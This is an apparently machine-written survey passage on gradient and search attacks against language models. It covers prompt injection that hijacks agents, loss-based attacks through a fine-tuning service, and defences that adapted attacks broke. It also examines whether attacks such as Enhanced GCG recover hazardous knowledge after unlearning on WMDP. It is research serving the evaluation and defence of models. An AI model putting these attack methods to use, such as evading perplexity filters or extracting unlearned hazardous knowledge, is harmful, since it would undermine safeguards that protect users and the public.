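### From a forced word to a hijacked agent

All the gradient attacks on defended models described here need the model's weights. An attacker targeting a hosted model needs another way to tell whether a change to the string helps. Labunets and colleagues (*Fun-tuning*, 2025) found one in the service that lets customers fine-tune Google's Gemini models on their own examples.

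The fine-tuning service reports a training loss, which measures how unlikely the desired reply is under the model. An attacker can upload an injected prompt with the reply they want and set the learning rate close to zero, so that training barely changes the model. The reported loss then approximates the score that GCG would compute from the weights. Labunets and colleagues used these losses instead of gradients to choose among candidate strings, and reported success rates of 65% to 82% on Gemini models. A provider can prevent this attack by withholding the losses, but honest customers use them to check their training.

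Hijacking an agent is harder than making a model output a particular word. In the AlpacaFarm test, the attack succeeds once the model outputs "Hacked", and a jailbreak usually only has to force the opening words of the reply. But to send an attacker someone's files, an agent has to choose the right tool, write the call in a valid format and fill in the correct file name and address. It may first have to look something up, so the attacker can't always know the exact text of the call in advance. GCG usually optimizes for one exact sequence of tokens, and an agent can begin that sequence and still produce a call that does nothing.

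Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG and TAP to AgentDojo to test whether injected instructions led agents to act on them. In TAP, a language model writes and refines readable injections. An attack counted as a success only if the agent's tool calls carried out the attacker's task in the simulated environment. It did not count if the agent only described a call convincingly or called a tool that doesn't exist. GCG did worse than TAP.

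Gradient search can still make agents misuse tools. Pandya and colleagues tested only fixed targets, but they cite *Imprompter* (2024), which used GCG to make agents leak information from earlier in a conversation. That attack needs a target that changes with the private data, much as the search for system prompts did.

A developer who tests only with GCG may therefore miss easier attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, including gradient search, reinforcement learning, injections refined by a language model, and human attackers. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

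A fixed, handwritten attack on AgentDojo succeeded against the 27B and 70B versions of Meta-SecAlign about 2% of the time. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead used the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection. It succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks with up to 800 attempts per task. The number of attempts accounts for some of the difference, but an attacker who can send many emails or repeatedly edit a web page may also get many attempts.

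SecPO, the new defence, reduced this to 8.8%. It trains the model on strong, readable injections and changes one term in SecAlign's loss, π₀. In SecAlign, π₀ is based on the undefended model's response to the injected input, so training partly keeps the new model close to behaviour that was already insecure. SecPO computes π₀ from the same input without the injection.

Chen and colleagues built SecPO mainly to defend against attackers who can't obtain the model's weights. They consider gradient attacks less important in practice because these produce gibberish, which is easy to catch with a perplexity filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. An attacker can respond by adding a term to the loss that favours more natural text, though this makes the search harder. Attackers can also obtain the weights of some deployed models. Meta-SecAlign's weights are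 public, so an attacker can run gradient searches on the same model that a company has deployed.

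## Can GCG show whether unlearned knowledge is gone?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. A developer might want to remove personal data, a copyrighted book or information that would help someone build a weapon. The developer then needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. GCG can test this by searching for a string that brings back the right answers. If it finds one, either the model still holds the knowledge or the string itself supplied the answers.

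### WMDP, RMU and NPO

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote questions about the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge so that the benchmark would be safe to publish. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones.

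Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions. Later studies use a smaller set, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers usually take the model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so even a model that would have refused to answer gets a score.

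The best-known unlearning method tested on WMDP is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous topics. It trains the model to minimise

E[ ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² ] + α E[ ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖² ]

Here h gives the activations at one layer of the model being trained, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text x_f towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by c. The second keeps activations on harmless text x_r close to the original model's, and α sets its weight.

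Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on the model's outputs instead. For a hazardous question x with correct answer y, it minimises

−(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] )

The symbols mean the same as in SecAlign's loss, but this loss includes only a reply to avoid, with no preferred reply. It falls as the correct answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model, and levels off once the answer is very unlikely.

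### Why the first GCG test failed

Li and colleagues ran the first GCG test on Yi-34B, an open chat model. They reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question until the original model refused to answer them. GCG got the answers out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU.

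They ran this test on CUT, a version of their method that pushes activations in a "novice" direction instead of a random one. Later papers cite the result as evidence about RMU.

Two questions are a small sample, and the search may have failed for a reason other than missing knowledge. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU prevents an attacker from working out which changes to a string would help. Their analysis assumes that RMU moves every token of a hazardous text to almost the same random point, plus a small random error. The later layers then receive nearly the same input whatever the attacker writes, so the gradient is a poor guide to which token to swap. Computing the true loss of each candidate probably doesn't help much either, since the same random error affects it.

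They count this as a strength of RMU, and it may be one when outsiders can only query the model. But it makes GCG a poor test of whether the knowledge is gone, because the search would fail whether or not the model still held it. Standard GCG had also made SecAlign look stronger than it was.

### Enhanced GCG

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) redesigned the attack to exploit RMU's weakness. Hazardous words trigger RMU's noise, which then persists through all the tokens that follow. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares such words to the trigger of a backdoor and shows that one of them can disrupt the model's answer to a harmless question. A suffix comes after the noise has started, so Enhanced GCG uses a prefix, which can stop the model from recognising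 the topic.

The attack also has a different loss. It still makes the model's reply resemble the original model's, but it adds a term for the distance between the two models' activations. In simplified form, the term is

Σₗ Σᵢ wᵢ ‖hₗ(tᵢ | x, q) − h⁰ₗ(tᵢ | x, q)‖²

where x is the prefix, q is the question, and tᵢ is the i-th token of the text on which the attack compares the models. For RMU, the sum covers layers 5, 6 and 7, where the unlearning took place. It includes the tokens of the question itself, and the weight wᵢ falls from 2 to 1 so that early tokens count more. This gives the search something to follow even while the model's output is still gibberish.

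Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix, which had at least 100 tokens, on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. They then placed it before every question in the benchmark. They attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and their own NPO version. For comparison, they trained a version to refuse hazardous questions using DPO, the preference method behind SecAlign. Refusal training would not be expected to erase knowledge, so the DPO model serves as a baseline for knowledge that is only hidden.

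The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly.

| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The prefix restored about 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 47% of that lost to NPO and 58% of that lost to refusal training. By this measure, RMU hid the knowledge no better than refusal training did.

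On cybersecurity, the prefix raised RMU's accuracy from 27.7% to 35.3%, NPO's from 32.7% to 37.0% and DPO's from 33.5% to 36.7%. The original model scored only 42.6%, so there was less accuracy to recover. Łucki and colleagues warn that these results are more volatile.

Other methods recovered more from RMU than GCG did. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the harmless biology data brought its accuracy back to 61.6%. To remove directions, Łucki and colleagues averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, then subtracted that component while the unlearned model ran. This doesn't retrain the model or add text to the prompt. When they calculated the directions without the original model, accuracy still reached 54.6%, so these answers very likely came from the unlearned model's own weights.

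### A second team gets a different result

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, ran Łucki and colleagues' released code on the same public RMU model. Accuracy on the biology questions rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%.

| Setting | Łucki and colleagues | Diamant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers attacked | 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 6 and 7 |
| Shortest prefix | 100 tokens | 100 tokens |
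| Penalty for unnatural text | Dropped | Kept, with a multiplier of 1.5 |
| Extra weight on early tokens | Yes, for RMU | Not listed |

The penalty for unnatural text, or fluency term, comes from the attack that enhanced GCG builds on. The penalty makes the search harder, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because enhanced GCG worked well on other unlearned models with the penalty in place. On Llama-3-8B, which scored 69.1% before unlearning, it raised accuracy from 29.5% to 54.2% for NPO, from 26.1% to 60.1% for SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO), and from 27.4% to 62.5% for the OrthoGrad method.

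The problem therefore seems specific to RMU. Diamant and colleagues may have run the attack without the adjustments for RMU. The prompt format could also explain it, since Łucki and colleagues found strings that reached 51.4% with the model's chat formatting and 31.2% without it, or the reverse. Neither team tested these explanations.

Still, the result for this model is a false negative. Łucki and colleagues had recovered all of its lost accuracy by removing directions, so the knowledge was there when Diamant and colleagues' search failed to find it. Someone who saw only the 36.4% might conclude that RMU had mostly worked. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is much more robust than the other methods, whereas Łucki and colleagues found NPO more robust than RMU. The two teams used different NPO models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

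RMU also resisted extraction on Llama-3-8B, where accuracy rose only from 25.0% to 28.1%. But that model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 60.1% to 40.2%. A badly damaged model can resist extraction because it can no longer answer questions.

To detect such damage, Diamant and colleagues' benchmark, WMDP++, adds 100 safe but expert-level questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on topics close to the hazardous ones. The public RMU model scored only about one point below the original on MMLU, but it answered 47% of the safe biology questions correctly, compared with 98% for the original. WMDP++ also reports the highest accuracy that any of several attacks achieves. Enhanced GCG was usually the strongest attack, but against a Zephyr model unlearned with a method called ELM, it reached 49.3%, while a scripted conversation that needed no access to the weights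 reached 54.1%.

### Could the string have supplied the answers?

If a researcher optimises a string until an unlearned model answers one question correctly, that doesn't prove the model still knows the answer. The string may have forced the answer, just as strings forced random digits in the numbers test.

Testing on held-out questions deals with the simplest version of this problem. Łucki and colleagues ran the search on six questions and tested on 1,273, so almost all the recovered answers were to questions the search had not used.

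Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that this isn't enough. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so they estimate that the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, so in principle it could encode all the recovered answers.

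But the search would also have needed a way to obtain those answers from six questions. Feng and colleagues tried to show that this can happen. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prefix on that copy using seven questions. With this prefix, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They conclude that the prefix carried knowledge into the model. It may instead have helped a small model use knowledge it already had, for example by making it better at multiple-choice questions. Repeating the experiment with a copy trained on wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. If the prefix still raised accuracy, it would be very unlikely to have carried the right answers into the model.

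Their other finding does more to weaken the practical claim. With enhanced GCG, the unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time, but it scored only 26.3% when they judged its written answer. Łucki and colleagues had similarly found that some of their best prefixes restored accuracy without making the model able to hold a conversation, while others made it talk fluently but often wrongly. Choosing the right letter on unseen questions is still evidence of remaining knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker could get a usable explanation out of the model.

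A better control is a model that never learned the facts. If the same attack "recovers" as much from that model, we can't tell from the recovery whether unlearning worked. For real biology, this control would require training another large model without the relevant papers, which is expensive. Using invented facts is cheaper. TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark, consists of questions about 200 authors who don't exist.

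Feng and colleagues used TOFU to check fine-tuning, the attack that had recovered so much from RMU. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so could not have learned about the authors in its questions, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the others, evidently because the questions contained patterns that helped the model guess. In an unlearning test, the same improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge.

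The Dynamic Unlearning Attack, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), needs the same controls. It optimises suffixes to bring back unlearned facts, and recovered them for 55.2% of questions even without access to the unlearned model's weights. That result is stronger evidence that the knowledge remains for questions that weren't used to optimise the suffixes. For questions that were, one would want to know how often the attack produces correct answers from a model that was never taught them.

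### Comparing the length of the prompt with the length of the answer

Another way to handle forced answers is to measure how much the prompt had to contribute. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the Adversarial Compression Ratio (ACR) of a text y as

ACR(y) = |y| / |x*|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the text and x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly. They count a text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. If a six-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 24 / 6 = 4, so most of the quotation must have come from the model. If the shortest prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8, and the prompt might have contained everything. The main string from the numbers test gives a ratio of 15 / 256, or about 0.06, though a shorter one might have worked.

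A ratio of 1 is a sensible threshold because random text can rarely exceed it, however good the search is. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt produces only one output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 32,000 times as many texts of a given length as shorter prompts, so at most about one random text in 32,000 can have a ratio above 1. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random tokens, so it needs a separate check. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that text published after a model's training had low ratios, while many famous quotations had high ones.

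The GCG search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens and runs for up to 200 steps. If it succeeds, it tries again with one fewer token. If it fails, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. The search may miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one but not lower. A high measured ratio is therefore good evidence of memorisation, while a low one is inconclusive.

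In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat produced a famous quotation when two optimised tokens followed a request for a quote. When a system prompt told it not to give famous quotes, the model refused the plain request but still produced the same quotation when given a short optimised string. Under the same method, models trained to forget particular content could still reproduce it at ratios not much below the original model's.

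The ACR suits passages that a model might recite, but not WMDP's usual format, where the answer is a single letter. That letter is one token, so only an empty prompt could be shorter. When Feng and colleagues adapted the measure to WMDP, they instead set a maximum prompt length for each type of answer. The results depended on the type. When the model had to write out the answer to a biology question, RMU made extraction harder than in the original model, while NPO seemed to make it easier.

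### Looking for knowledge without an attack

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, try to avoid the problem by measuring activations directly. They give a model a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, then the same question with the identifying details removed, and subtract one set of activations from the other. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model has knowledge of the subject, and in scattered directions if it doesn't.

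To represent ignorance, they used TOFU's invented authors, and all ten models they tested answered every question about these authors wrongly. In all ten, their best measures showed more scatter for the invented authors than for Harry Potter. Tests on WMDP lack this kind of control, a subject the models were never trained on. However, a model's knowledge of a world-famous series differs from its knowledge of made-up people by much more than one deleted fact.

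They then applied five unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, to three models and attacked the unlearned models in four ways, including GCG. Some of the measures correlated with how much knowledge GCG recovered, but different measures predicted the success of prompts containing examples. The direction of the relationship also depended on the attack, so more scatter did not always mean that the knowledge was harder to recover. A developer who found scattered activations after unlearning would still have to run the attacks.
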